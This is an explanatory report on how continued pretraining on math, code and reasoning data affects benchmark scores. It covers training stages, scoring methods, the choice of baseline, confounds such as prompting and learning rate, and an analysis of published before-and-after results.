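# Does continued pretraining on reasoning-focused data improve language models on math, code and logic benchmarks, and compared with what?

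## How continued pretraining works and how the benchmarks score it

Continued pretraining means taking a language model that has finished its general training and training it further, by the same method, on a large body of selected text. To improve reasoning, developers select mathematics, code, problems with worked solutions, and long step-by-step answers written by other models. They then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and commonly report higher scores in math, programming and logic. How much a higher score means depends on which other model they compare with, and on details of training and marking that readers can't learn from the score alone.

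### From raw text to a reasoning model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. General pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually comes next in the training text gets a higher probability.

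Few developers publish what they do at each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The smaller of the two sizes, with 7 billion weights, was first trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs and code. This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and may well follow a question with another question.

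The team then continued pretraining, in a stage it calls midtraining, on 100 billion tokens from a mix heavy in math, code and worked reasoning. This was less than 2% of the number of tokens in the first stage. Another 50 billion tokens prepared the model for long documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came next. For the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the team used about 2.3 million prompts with answers, followed by preference tuning on 150,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse. The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries problems and a checker rewards the correct answers. This order is still in use, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same six stages for a new open model.

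### One problem, trained on three ways

Suppose the training data contain this text:

> A baker packs 6 rolls in each bag. She fills 7 bags and has 4 rolls left over. How many rolls did she bake? Seven bags hold 7 × 6 = 42 rolls. Adding the 4 left over gives 46. The answer is 46.

In continued pretraining this is a document like any other. The training program minimizes the next-token loss

$$L_{\text{pretrain}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

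where T is the number of tokens, x_t is the token at position t, x_{<t} is everything before it, and p_θ is the probability that the model assigns with its current weights θ. Every token counts, those of the question included. Nothing in the opening words tells the model that the baker packs 6 rolls and not 8, so it might give the "6" a probability of 2%, which adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the sum. After "7 × 6 =" it might give "42" a probability of 90%, which adds only 0.1. Training pushes on both. The model picks up how people phrase word problems along with how they solve them.

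SFT uses the same formula with a mask. In the version that *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an early study of open fine-tuning data, wrote down, tokens of the answer carry a weight of 1 and tokens of the prompt a weight of 0. The question still enters the model as context, but a bad guess at the "6" costs nothing. One can put the difference in a line, since the log-probability of the whole text splits in two:

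$$\log p(\text{question, solution}) = \log p(\text{question}) + \log p(\text{solution} \mid \text{question})$$

Continued pretraining works on both terms and SFT on the last one only.

Developers mask different parts of the training text from the loss. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the loss for the direct-answer version covers every assistant turn of a conversation, while the loss for the reasoning version covers only the final turn and its reasoning trace. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of math problems in Bangla, used the same mask in both training conditions so that the effect of the data would not be confounded with the effect of the loss. Comparisons between continued pretraining and SFT on the same problems can be confounded in the same way.

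Besides the mask, three other things change. SFT puts the text in a chat format, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. It also uses a smaller learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model, the rate starts at 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ and falls to zero in continued pretraining, whereas SFT runs at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Finally, SFT goes over its examples twice, while continued pretraining goes over each source at most once. The smaller learning rate is partly meant to limit forgetting, because large steps move the weights further from their values after general pretraining. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) treats a low learning rate and the inclusion of old data as two remedies for forgetting.

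RL uses even less of the text, only the question and the final answer. The model writes several solutions to the question, and a program compares each final answer with 46. In Olmo 3's math training, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward for all attempts in its group, which are answers to the same question. If three of eight attempts reach 46, the average is 0.375. Training then makes the tokens of the three correct attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.625, and those of the other five less likely, with a weight of −0.375. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model can't learn from the group, so the team drops it. RL on a problem can therefore help only if the model already solves it sometimes, which is one reason developers care so much about what the base model learned earlier.

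### Where continued pretraining shades into fine-tuning

The stages differ in loss, format, learning rate and repetition, but their data is becoming less distinct. Olmo 3's continued-pretraining mix includes the SFT data from Tülu 3, an earlier fine-tuning recipe, and part of Flan, an older collection of language tasks written as instructions. It also includes reasoning traces, the long working-out that a model writes before its answer. Together these make up about 14% of the mix. The team removed the chat markers, because a base model that trains on them starts to print them in its answers, and joined the turns with blank lines. The model therefore trains on each question and answer as plain text, with the loss on both.

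The model in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) goes much further. Long reasoning traces make up 86.1% of its 1.2-trillion-token midtraining stage and 75.0% of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage that follows. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) describes a single stage as both supervised fine-tuning and mid-training, and includes 8,000 problems from the GSM8K benchmark in it. The midtraining data of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, also includes the GSM8K training problems, according to a survey of published recipes by Mo, Shi and colleagues, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). A model called a "base model" may therefore have been trained on more than raw text.

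The terminology varies, as the practice does. In *Notes on Midtraining*, Wolfe (2026) says that continued pretraining commonly means further training of an existing model, often someone else's, while midtraining means a planned stage in a developer's own pipeline. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) distinguishes them by how much general text stays in the training mix. Midtraining keeps some, and continued pretraining is the limiting case that keeps none. *ZGCM-1* (2026) defines one as a form of the other. Because all of these use next-token training, this report calls them all continued pretraining, but the amount of general text kept in the mix needs to be checked in each case.

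### What goes into the mix

Olmo 3's 100 billion tokens are a fair example of "reasoning-focused data". About 19% is math. Some of this is web pages that another model, Qwen3, rewrote into cleaner explanations. For another part, TinyMATH, the team generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark, then Python solutions, and then dialogues discussing the solutions. A further 20% is code, half from public repositories and half Python that a model had cleaned up. In some of the repository files, the team moved a middle section to the end to train Olmo 3 to fill in missing code.

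Reasoning traces account for about 8%. For one set of them, a program generated puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini models wrote long solutions, and a checker removed the wrong ones. Question-and-answer text on general knowledge and reading accounts for 14%, and the instruction data accounts for 6%.

These materials differ greatly in how closely they resemble the tests. Math data includes both web pages on algebra and about 750,000 exercises very similar to a benchmark's own. A rise in the MATH score would mean something different after training on the web pages than after training on the exercises.

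The last third of the mix is web pages and academic PDFs, most of them from the pool used for general pretraining. Reusing earlier training data in this way is called replay. According to Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, training on a new kind of text improves the model on that text but can degrade what it could do before. Mixing in old text limits the damage, but under a fixed budget each token of replay replaces a token of new material. The share of replay varies widely between developers. Llama 3 gave new datasets a weight of 30% and its usual pretraining blend 70%, according to Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, whereas replay in *ZGCM-1* falls from 13% to 9% during mid-training.

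Fixed shares like these are guesses about what the model will forget, whereas Thede and colleagues measure forgetting during training. For each piece of old text, they subtract the original model's loss from the current model's loss. This difference starts at zero and grows as the model forgets the text. New text gets a comparable score, the gap between the current model's loss and that of a model already specialized in the new material. The highest-scoring texts from both pools make up the next training batch. The method still requires old text, which people who continue training someone else's model often don't have. The pretraining data for the Qwen3.5 models are not public, so the team substituted data from Nvidia's Nemotron.

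### The tests

The baker's problem would fit into GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them reserved for testing. Each takes a few steps of arithmetic and has a number as its answer. MATH has 5,000 test problems from high-school competitions, on topics from algebra to number theory. A typical one might ask for which values of c the equation x² + cx + 9 = 0 has exactly one real solution. The answer is 6 and −6, and the marking program must accept it in either order and in any reasonable notation. MATH500 is a sample of 500 of these test problems. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a much harder contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. It has 15 problems per paper and two papers a year, so "AIME 2025" usually means 30 questions. All of these tests mark only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets full marks and a sound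 argument with a slip at the end gets none.

Code is easier to mark fairly because a computer can run it. HumanEval consists of 164 small Python tasks. The model gets a function's name, its inputs and a description of what the function should do, then writes the body, which must pass a set of tests. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so testers can use only problems newer than a model's training data. In half of CRUXEval, the model gets a short finished function and an input, and predicts the output. For example, if the function reverses a word and drops the first letter of the result, the model should answer that "plum" becomes "ulp". In the other half, the model gets the function and an output, and any input that would produce that output is correct.

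The logic tests are meant to separate inference from knowledge. Each BoardgameQA question gives some facts, some rules that may conflict, and which rule takes priority. For example, suppose any animal with a hat attacks the cat, dogs never attack the cat, the second rule takes priority, and the dog has a hat. The claim that the dog attacks the cat is then disproved. The model must label each claim as proved, disproved or unknown, so random guessing gets about a third right. KOR-Bench uses newly invented rules, so memory helps little. Its questions involve new arithmetic operators, ciphers, puzzles, and stories with altered facts. For example, if a ※ b means 3a − b, then 4 ※ 5 is 7.

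GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The questions require substantial scientific knowledge. GPQA-Diamond is not a math, code or logic benchmark, but many developers include it in a "reasoning" average, so it helps to check which benchmarks an average includes.

### From answers to a score

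A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so testers usually use few-shot prompting, in which they put some solved examples before the test question and the model continues the pattern. Ettinger and colleagues use eight examples for GSM8K, four for MATH and three for HumanEval when they test base models. They test their finished chat and reasoning models with zero-shot prompting, which gives only the question and perhaps an instruction. The choice of prompting method can change a base model's score considerably.

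Next, a program has to find the answer in what the model wrote, a step called answer extraction. It may take the last number in the text, the contents of a LaTeX box, or the letter after "the answer is". For reasoning models, the Olmo team first deletes the thinking trace. Extraction can fail on a correct solution. A model that ends with "forty-six rolls in all" may get no credit for the baker's problem. If it learns to finish with "The answer is 46" instead, its score rises even though its arithmetic is no better. Length limits also affect scores. The same team allows 512 tokens for a base model's GSM8K answer and 32,768 for a reasoning model's answers.

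Models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same question can come out right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and testers estimate it by averaging over several. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With n attempts on a question, c of them correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

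The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. On GSM8K, the Olmo team samples eight answers per question from a base model and reports both pass@1 and pass@4. If two of the eight are right, pass@1 is 25%, while pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. Pass@4 indicates whether the model can find a solution in a few attempts, which is useful to know before RL. Pass@1 is the accuracy a user gets when asking once with no way to check the answer.

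Repeated sampling removes only some of the noise in a score. For AIME, the team draws 32 answers per question, which averages out most of the luck in any one attempt, but there are still only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points.

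## What a gain can be measured against

Developers can measure a gain against at least seven baselines, and a model that gains 30 points over one may gain only 6 over another.

### Seven comparisons

$S(M)$ is the score of model $M$ on a test, with the same prompt and marking every time. $M_0$ is the base model, and $M_R$ is that model after continued pretraining on reasoning-focused data. $M_G$ and $M_D$ are the base model after continued pretraining on the same number of tokens as $M_R$, with general text for $M_G$ and ordinary text from the domain, such as web pages about math, for $M_D$. For later training, $F$ stands for SFT, $L$ for RL and $T$ for training on the test's own task. $F_R$ is SFT on the same problems used in the continued pretraining of $M_R$.

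| Comparison | Difference in score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Untouched base model | $S(M_R) - S(M_0)$ | Does the new model score higher than the one it started from? |
| (2) Equal tokens of general text | $S(M_R) - S(M_G)$ | Does the choice of text matter, or would any further training have helped? |
| (3) Equal tokens of ordinary domain text | $S(M_R) - S(M_D)$ | Do worked problems help more than other text on the subject? |
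| (4) Same problems used for SFT | $S(M_R) - S(F_R(M_0))$ | Is continued pretraining a better use of these problems than SFT? |
| (5) Both after identical SFT | $S(F(M_R)) - S(F(M_0))$ | Does the gain survive fine-tuning? |
| (6) Both after identical RL | $S(L(M_R)) - S(L(M_0))$ | Does the new model give RL a better start? |
| (7) Both after training on the test task | $S(T(M_R)) - S(T(M_0))$ | Is the new model still ahead when both know the type of question? |

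Comparison (1) needs no second training run, but the gain it gives includes the effects of everything that changed, not just the data. The baseline can also change within a single report. In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tested candidate datasets in short runs, typically on 5 billion tokens of the candidate and 5 billion of web text. Their standard baseline was a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, which is comparison (2). For the math datasets, however, they give gains over the model as it was before the short run, which is comparison (1). On that basis, the math data inherited from OLMo 2 added 10.4 points on MATH. A new set of reasoning traces added about 14 points on a version of the same benchmark, but over a much harder baseline, a run that was already strong in math and code, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

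The general text used as a control in comparison (2) can make a model worse, which makes the gain from the new data look larger. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on another 50 billion tokens, of which 30 billion were scientific papers interleaved with a made-up account of how the author planned each part. A control model got 50 billion tokens of educational web text, and every model then went through the same SFT. The best of three paper-trained models averaged 46.8 over five tests of knowledge, science, math and code, compared with 44.3 for the control and 46.3 for the base model with SFT alone. It therefore scored 2.5 points higher than the model trained on equal tokens of web text, but only 0.5 higher than the model with no continued pretraining. With one training run per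 dataset, half a point could easily be noise.

The comparisons can also be combined. Xu and colleagues got their 2.5 points by combining (2) and (5), with $M_G$ replacing $M_0$ in the formula for (5). Liu and colleagues did the same in their main experiment. They continued training their control model on general web text for the same number of tokens, kept all other training details identical, and then gave both models the same SFT.

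Comparisons (3) and (4) require changing where the problems appear in training. In *Advancing Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Llama 2 on general text plus 14.7 billion tokens of math text. In a second version, they replaced about half of the math text with 7.2 billion tokens of problems and solutions, which gives comparison (3). For comparison (4), they took the first version and used the same 7.2 billion tokens for SFT. The SFT model had therefore already been through continued pretraining on ordinary math text, so the result is about where to put the problems when a developer is doing some continued pretraining anyway.

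### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model's score is $a \times f$, where $a$ is the share of problems it solves and $f$ is the share of those solutions whose final answer the marking program reads correctly. A base model may solve the baker's problem but then continue into a new question, so the program extracts the wrong number. Suppose also that SFT teaches every model to state its answer clearly but teaches it no math.

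| Model | Solves ($a$) | Readable ($f$) | Score before SFT | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, $M_0$ | 54% | 50% | 27 | 54 |
| After general text, $M_G$ | 56% | 50% | 28 | 56 |
| After reasoning-focused data, $M_R$ | 60% | 95% | 57 | 60 |

The new model gains 30 points (57 − 27) under comparison (1) and 6 points (60 − 54) under comparison (5). Both figures are correct, and most of the difference between them comes from answer format, which the base model learns in SFT anyway.

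The last column splits the 6 points neatly. Extra training of any kind accounts for 2 of them, since general text raised the share solved from 54% to 56%, and the content of the reasoning-focused data accounts for the other 4. The 30 points are harder to split. Writing $\Delta a$ and $\Delta f$ for the changes from the base model to the new one,

$$S(M_R) - S(M_0) = f_0\,\Delta a + a_0\,\Delta f + \Delta a\,\Delta f = 3 + 24.3 + 2.7$$

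The first term is the gain from better problem-solving if the format had stayed the same (1 point from extra training and 2 from content). The second is the gain from the new format if problem-solving had stayed the same. The remaining 2.7 points come from problems that the new model both newly solves and newly answers in a readable form. These points require both changes, so any rule for dividing them between the two is arbitrary.

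In practice, SFT also teaches some math, so if the new model's lead shrinks after SFT, the lead may have come mostly from format, or the new model may have been better at math and the base model caught up by learning the same math. To avoid this ambiguity, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned both of their versions on only 1% of the problems, too few to teach much math. Both scores rose by similar amounts, mainly because the models stopped giving inconsistent and repetitive answers. This suggests that format explained little of the gap between the two versions, unlike in the invented example, where format training adds 27 points to the base model and 3 to the new one.

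Stages of training can also reinforce each other. In *EvoLM* (2025), by Qi, Nie and colleagues, the benefit of RL tended to grow with the amount of math text in continued pretraining. Without any such text, a one-billion-parameter model did worse on some measures after RL than after SFT alone. If the gain from RL depends on continued pretraining, it makes little sense to divide the total gain between the two. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also reports that adding 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text substantially improved RL results on MATH. But this raised the total from 50 to 60 billion tokens, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

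The effect of the amount of data depends on when it is introduced. Liu and colleagues found that a mix with 80% code worked best when it started early in pretraining, but did much worse than a mix with 10% code when it started late. A gain measured at one starting point therefore may not hold at another.

### What else to hold fixed

The learning rate probably complicates these comparisons the most. Developers usually lower it towards zero at the end of a run, which makes the loss fall quickly. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 team introduced the new data and began lowering the rate to zero in the same stage, so comparison (1) measures the combined effect of both changes. We can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the benefit of lowering the rate varies. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that it was greater for larger models, and generally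 greater with higher starting rates and smaller batches (the amount of text used for each update of the weights).

When the learning rate falls also matters. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), lowering the learning rate over only the last 10% of training, rather than throughout, made a set of math web pages about 28 times as data-efficient. In *ArchSpace* (2026), the ranking of training runs changed while the learning rate was falling. Unfinished runs are therefore a poor basis for comparison, and Qi and colleagues used only the final checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from complete schedules.

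Giving both models the same schedule solves only part of the problem, because a schedule can suit one dataset better than another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small GPT-2 model on a web dataset and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The original gave better results at the lower of two similar learning rates, but worse results at the higher one. The team argues that each dataset should be judged at its own best settings, since developers tune their settings to the data they end up using. That seems right for choosing data, provided that both datasets get the same amount of tuning. Liu and colleagues chose their SFT learning rates by a search on the base model, which if anything favors that model.

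Batch size and the number of passes over the data can matter as much as the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports continued pretraining of Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of math text. The base model averaged 24.3 on three math tests. Continued pretraining with another team's settings raised the average to 30.6, smaller batches raised it to 34.5, and adding repeated passes raised it to 35.8. The gain by comparison (1) therefore ranges from 6.3 to 11.5 points with the same text.

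Differences in the number of passes over the data also complicate comparison (4). Chen and colleagues ran SFT for three passes and usually got the best result after about two. A full continued-pretraining run would have covered the same problems about four times, going by their batch size and mixing ratios.

"Equal" training also needs a definition, because it can mean the same text or the same number of steps. In *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026), a study of continued pretraining in Nepali, one of two vocabularies encoded the text in far fewer tokens, so it got 26% fewer training steps on the same text. Matching the number of steps instead reversed the gap between the two vocabularies on one base model and halved it on another. This problem arises in comparisons between model families, but not between two models with the same tokenizer.

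Checkpoint selection can favor one method by giving it more chances at a high score. Chen and colleagues took the continued-pretraining checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text, but reported the best of ten checkpoints for SFT. This favors SFT, so it can't explain why continued pretraining scored higher in their study. They also ran each test with zero-shot and few-shot prompts and kept the higher score. This is fair if every model is tested both ways, but the few-shot examples can hide a change in format.

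Random seeds fix the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the data in training and the tokens the model picks in testing. On small tests, scores vary widely with the testing seed alone. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three math tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved one model's AIME score by up to 8.

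If the standard deviation is 5 points and each model is tested once, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than the 6-point gain in the invented example. Testing each model ten times, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, reduces the standard error to 2.2 points. Repeated testing doesn't account for luck in training, but the developer can do so by training again with another seed, which takes a lot of compute in continued pretraining.

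### A developer's comparison and a scientist's

A developer choosing a recipe should compare the models that would ship. This means using comparison (5), or (6) if the product will go through RL, with the rival recipe in place of the base model, the same budget for both recipes and settings tuned for each. If a gain disappears after SFT, the recipe only added what SFT would have supplied anyway. Why a gain survives matters less to the developer. The Olmo 3 team used short runs as a first filter, then combined the promising datasets in full 100-billion-token runs and tested those models again after SFT. A developer who plans to release the base model as it is can stop at comparison (2).

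A scientist asking whether ability has grown has to rule out extra training, answer format and familiarity with the test. The closest single comparison is (7) with the general-text model on the right:

$$S(T(M_R)) - S(T(M_G))$$

$T$ is difficult to choose because it should make the two models equally familiar with the task without teaching either to reason better, and real training data tends to improve both familiarity and reasoning. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one math model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its MATH500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points with the choice of dataset. A scientist would want the gap between $M_R$ and $M_G$ to persist under several choices of $T$ before calling it a gain in ability.

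## Scores before and after training

The usual evidence for continued pretraining is a pair of scores, one for the base model and one for the same model after training. This comparison, (1) in the previous section, tends to show large gains, partly because raw base models handle test formats poorly. Changing the prompt can raise or lower a base model's score by more than ten points.

### The first tables, 2022 to 2024

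Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, built Google's Minerva models by continuing to pretrain PaLM, a general model, on math web pages and scientific papers, with 5% general text. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, rose from 8.8% to 33.6% on MATH but only from 56.5% to 58.8% on GSM8K. The two smaller versions trained on at least four times as many tokens and gained 12 and 19 points on GSM8K.

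In *Llemma* (2023), Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained Code Llama 7B, a programming model, on 200 billion tokens of math text and code. Its score rose from 4.5% to 18.0% on MATH and from 10.5% to 36.4% on GSM8K. The largest gain was on 32 multiple-choice SAT questions, from 9.4% to 53.1%. Code Llama's original score there was below the 25% expected from random guessing, which the team attributed largely to answers that never reached a valid final choice. When the models could use Python on the MATH problems, with the program's output as the answer, the gain was 4.3 points instead of 13.5. Python does the arithmetic and also settles the answer's format, so either could explain the smaller gain.

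In *MathCoder 2*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained four base models on three passes over 19.2 billion tokens of math text and code. On MATH, Llama 3 8B rose from 21.4% to 38.4% and Mistral-7B from 13.1% to 36.7%, while DeepSeekMath, which had already trained on a lot of math, gained only 2.4 points. Before training Code Llama, the team measured its score on the SAT questions at 25.0%, whereas Azerbayev and colleagues had measured 9.4%. A different test setup for the base model would therefore have removed about 16 points of the gain that Azerbayev and colleagues reported.

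### Seven models and one recipe

The broadest recent study of this kind is IBM's *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven base models the same continued pretraining on about 27 billion tokens each. The models have 3 to 24 billion weights and come from four families: IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama, Mistral, and Nvidia's Nemotron-H.

The mix contained filtered web pages, math web pages, public code and a large amount of question-and-answer text. The biggest source of math with worked solutions was a 36-billion-token collection that Nvidia had released for post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. The science data, about 1.2 billion tokens, was all reasoning traces. The team also added chat data, with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels before each turn, because earlier work had found that a little of it made later RL more stable. Much of the mix therefore had the same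 form as the tests, with questions followed by complete answers.

The table below shows scores before and after training, as percentages. "Math" is the mean of AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, and "Code" is the mean of LiveCodeBench and a set of problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

| Base model | Math | MATH500 alone | Code | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 9.0 → 48.8 | 26.1 → 81.1 | 2.1 → 10.6 | 22.6 → 29.1 |
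| Granite-4 Micro 3B | 26.3 → 43.0 | 50.4 → 79.4 | 1.3 → 8.6 | 21.6 → 34.3 |
| Granite-4-H Micro 3B | 13.3 → 46.6 | 30.2 → 82.7 | 0.7 → 11.8 | 20.9 → 32.7 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 18.0 → 39.5 | 49.5 → 76.6 | 2.4 → 11.8 | 4.2 → 32.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 → 41.3 | 1.7 → 70.7 | 0.1 → 9.8 | 26.9 → 24.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.2 → 36.4 | 6.5 → 73.5 | 0.0 → 5.8 | 20.2 → 21.0 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 9.5 → 47.0 | 26.9 → 80.8 | 0.2 → 10.1 | 22.6 → 22.1 |

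All seven models improved, by 17 to 41 points in math and 6 to 11 points in code. In an abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, Runwal and colleagues report a math gain of about 17 to 30 points for four of the models, but in the full paper the math averages of those four rise by 34 to 41 points. The abstract doesn't list the scores behind its range, so the two ranges can't be reconciled.

Scores vary far more before training than after it. On MATH500, the base models range from 1.7% to 50.4% and the trained models from 70.7% to 82.7%, so the size of each gain depends mostly on the starting score. Some starting scores seem to be poor measures of mathematical ability. Mistral-Small has eight times as many weights as Granite-4 Micro but scores 24 points lower before training, probably because Granite-4 Micro's general pretraining included more questions and answers, which made it better at handling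 the format of a test question.

The science results are weaker. Even after training, both Mistral models and Llama scored below 25% on GPQA-Diamond, the score expected from guessing. Nemotron-H gained 28 points, but it started at 4.2%, so it must have failed to give a valid answer most of the time before training. Measured from 25%, its gain would have been 7 points.

A second set of results in the paper for Granite-4 Micro, with the same data mix, also suggests that these science scores are unstable. Both general-ability averages match the first set to two decimal places, so this is almost certainly the same trained model tested again. But it scored 34.3% on GPQA-Diamond in one set and 25.9% in the other. On AIME 2024 it scored 27.2% and 23.6%.

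### Which data produced the gains

For Granite-3.3 8B, Runwal and colleagues compared three mixes, each with the same budget of 27 billion tokens.

| Mix | Math | Code | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.0 | 2.1 | 22.6 |
| Math | 36.4 | 2.8 | 17.3 |
| Math and code | 45.0 | 10.7 | 19.0 |
| Math, code and science | 48.8 | 10.6 | 29.1 |

No model in the study trained on 27 billion tokens of general text, and none received the same problems as SFT, so comparisons (2) and (4) are missing for math, where the gains are largest. The 40-point rise in Granite's math average could come from the math data, the long reasoning traces (whatever their subject), learning to finish an answer, or simply more training. The before-and-after scores can't separate these causes.

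The design is better for code, because the math-only model serves as a control trained on the same number of tokens without the added code data. It gained 0.7 points in code, while the model with code in its mix gained 8.6. The 7.9-point difference comes from the code data, but some of it may reflect learning the output format, since code data also teaches a model to end with a program that runs.

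The math-and-code model is a similar control for the effect of science data. Adding science data raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 10.1 points, from 19.0% to 29.1%. But random guessing scores about 25%, so a model can gain 6 of those points by choosing a letter for every question.

Oddly, the math average kept rising as other subjects were added under a fixed budget. Adding code data raised the MATH500 score from 60.5% to 74.2%, and adding science data raised it to 81.1%. Science data had a larger effect with Mistral-7B, from 47.7% to 70.7%, but no effect with Llama-3.1. A billion tokens of science traces could well teach a model to reason at length and then stop, but they probably can't teach it that much high-school math.

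The gains also came early. On Granite-4 Micro, with the math-and-code mix, the team tried four token budgets:

| Tokens (billions) | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3 | 1.3 |
| 10.5 | 40.2 | 9.6 |
| 15.7 | 42.1 | 9.0 |
| 26.2 | 42.2 | 8.7 |
| 31.5 | 42.4 | 7.6 |

The first 10.5 billion tokens produced 14 of the 16 points gained in math, and the code score was highest at that amount of training. One would expect gains to level off this quickly if the model were mainly learning a way of answering, but a small model could also reach the limit of how much math it can learn. A run on one billion tokens or fewer would have helped distinguish these explanations.

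Longer training texts helped somewhat. Raising the maximum length from about 8,000 tokens to 16,000 improved Granite-4 Micro's score from 79.4% to 82.5% on MATH500 and from 27.2% to 31.8% on AIME 2024. Going to 32,000 added little except in code. The starting checkpoint seemed to matter more. Two earlier checkpoints, from before the model's training on long documents, reached only 65.9% and 61.7% on MATH500 with the same data mix. Runwal and colleagues point out that the finished base model may simply have been a better starting point.

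### What the models lost

The training lowered Granite-3.3's scores on some benchmarks. Its score on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, fell from 83.5% to 78.1% with the full mix. Its scores on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by about as much.

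The average score on five general tests fell from 68.1 to 64.9 after training. The team's own average also includes GSM8K, a math test whose score rose by 18 points. That six-test average moved only from 66.2 to 66.5, so the team reports that general ability held up. The losses on the other five are modest given how much the math scores changed. The web text in the training mix probably limited them, but no run left that text out to check.

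Scores on long documents fell much more. The math and code training used texts of at most about 8,000 tokens. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find information in a long text, Granite-3.3's score after this training rose slightly at 8,000 tokens but fell from 59.1 to 6.5 at 128,000 tokens. Another 1,000 steps of training on long texts raised the 128,000-token score to 38.4. The best result, 42.2, came from averaging the weights of the old and new models, with 15% from the old, and then training on long texts.

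This repair also raised the code average from 10.7 to 25.5 in 1,000 steps, a bigger gain than the original 25,000 steps had brought. The long texts used for it included programming problems with longer reasoning. GPQA-Diamond dropped to 14.5%, well below the score expected from random guessing.

### How the prompt changes the base score

Several other teams have tested the same base models as IBM, and all got higher scores. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used simple prompts for the weaker models and always took the model's most likely next token. Lu and colleagues put four solved examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues kept the better of their zero-shot and few-shot scores. IBM's team sampled 64 answers per question with some randomness, allowed about 32,000 tokens for each, and listed no solved examples among its settings.

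| Base model | Runwal, MATH500 | Zeng, MATH500 | Lu or Chen, MATH | Runwal after training, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.7 | 4.2 | 13.1 (Lu) | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.5 | 13.6 | 19.7 (Chen) | 73.5 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 26.9 | 43.6 | – | 80.8 |

The question sets differ in the fourth column because MATH500 is only a sample of MATH. But sampling alone would rarely move a score in this range by more than 4 points, so it can't account for gaps of 11 and 13. Llama's score doubles between the second and third columns, which use the same 500 questions.

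Using the highest base score in each row would reduce the gain from 69 points to 58 for Mistral-7B, from 67 to 54 for Llama and from 54 to 37 for Mistral-Small. These figures are rough because they compare one team's base score with another team's score after training. Poor prompting seems to account for about a sixth to a third of the reported gain on MATH500. The remaining gain is large, but it is still measured against a model that hasn't learned to write long solutions.

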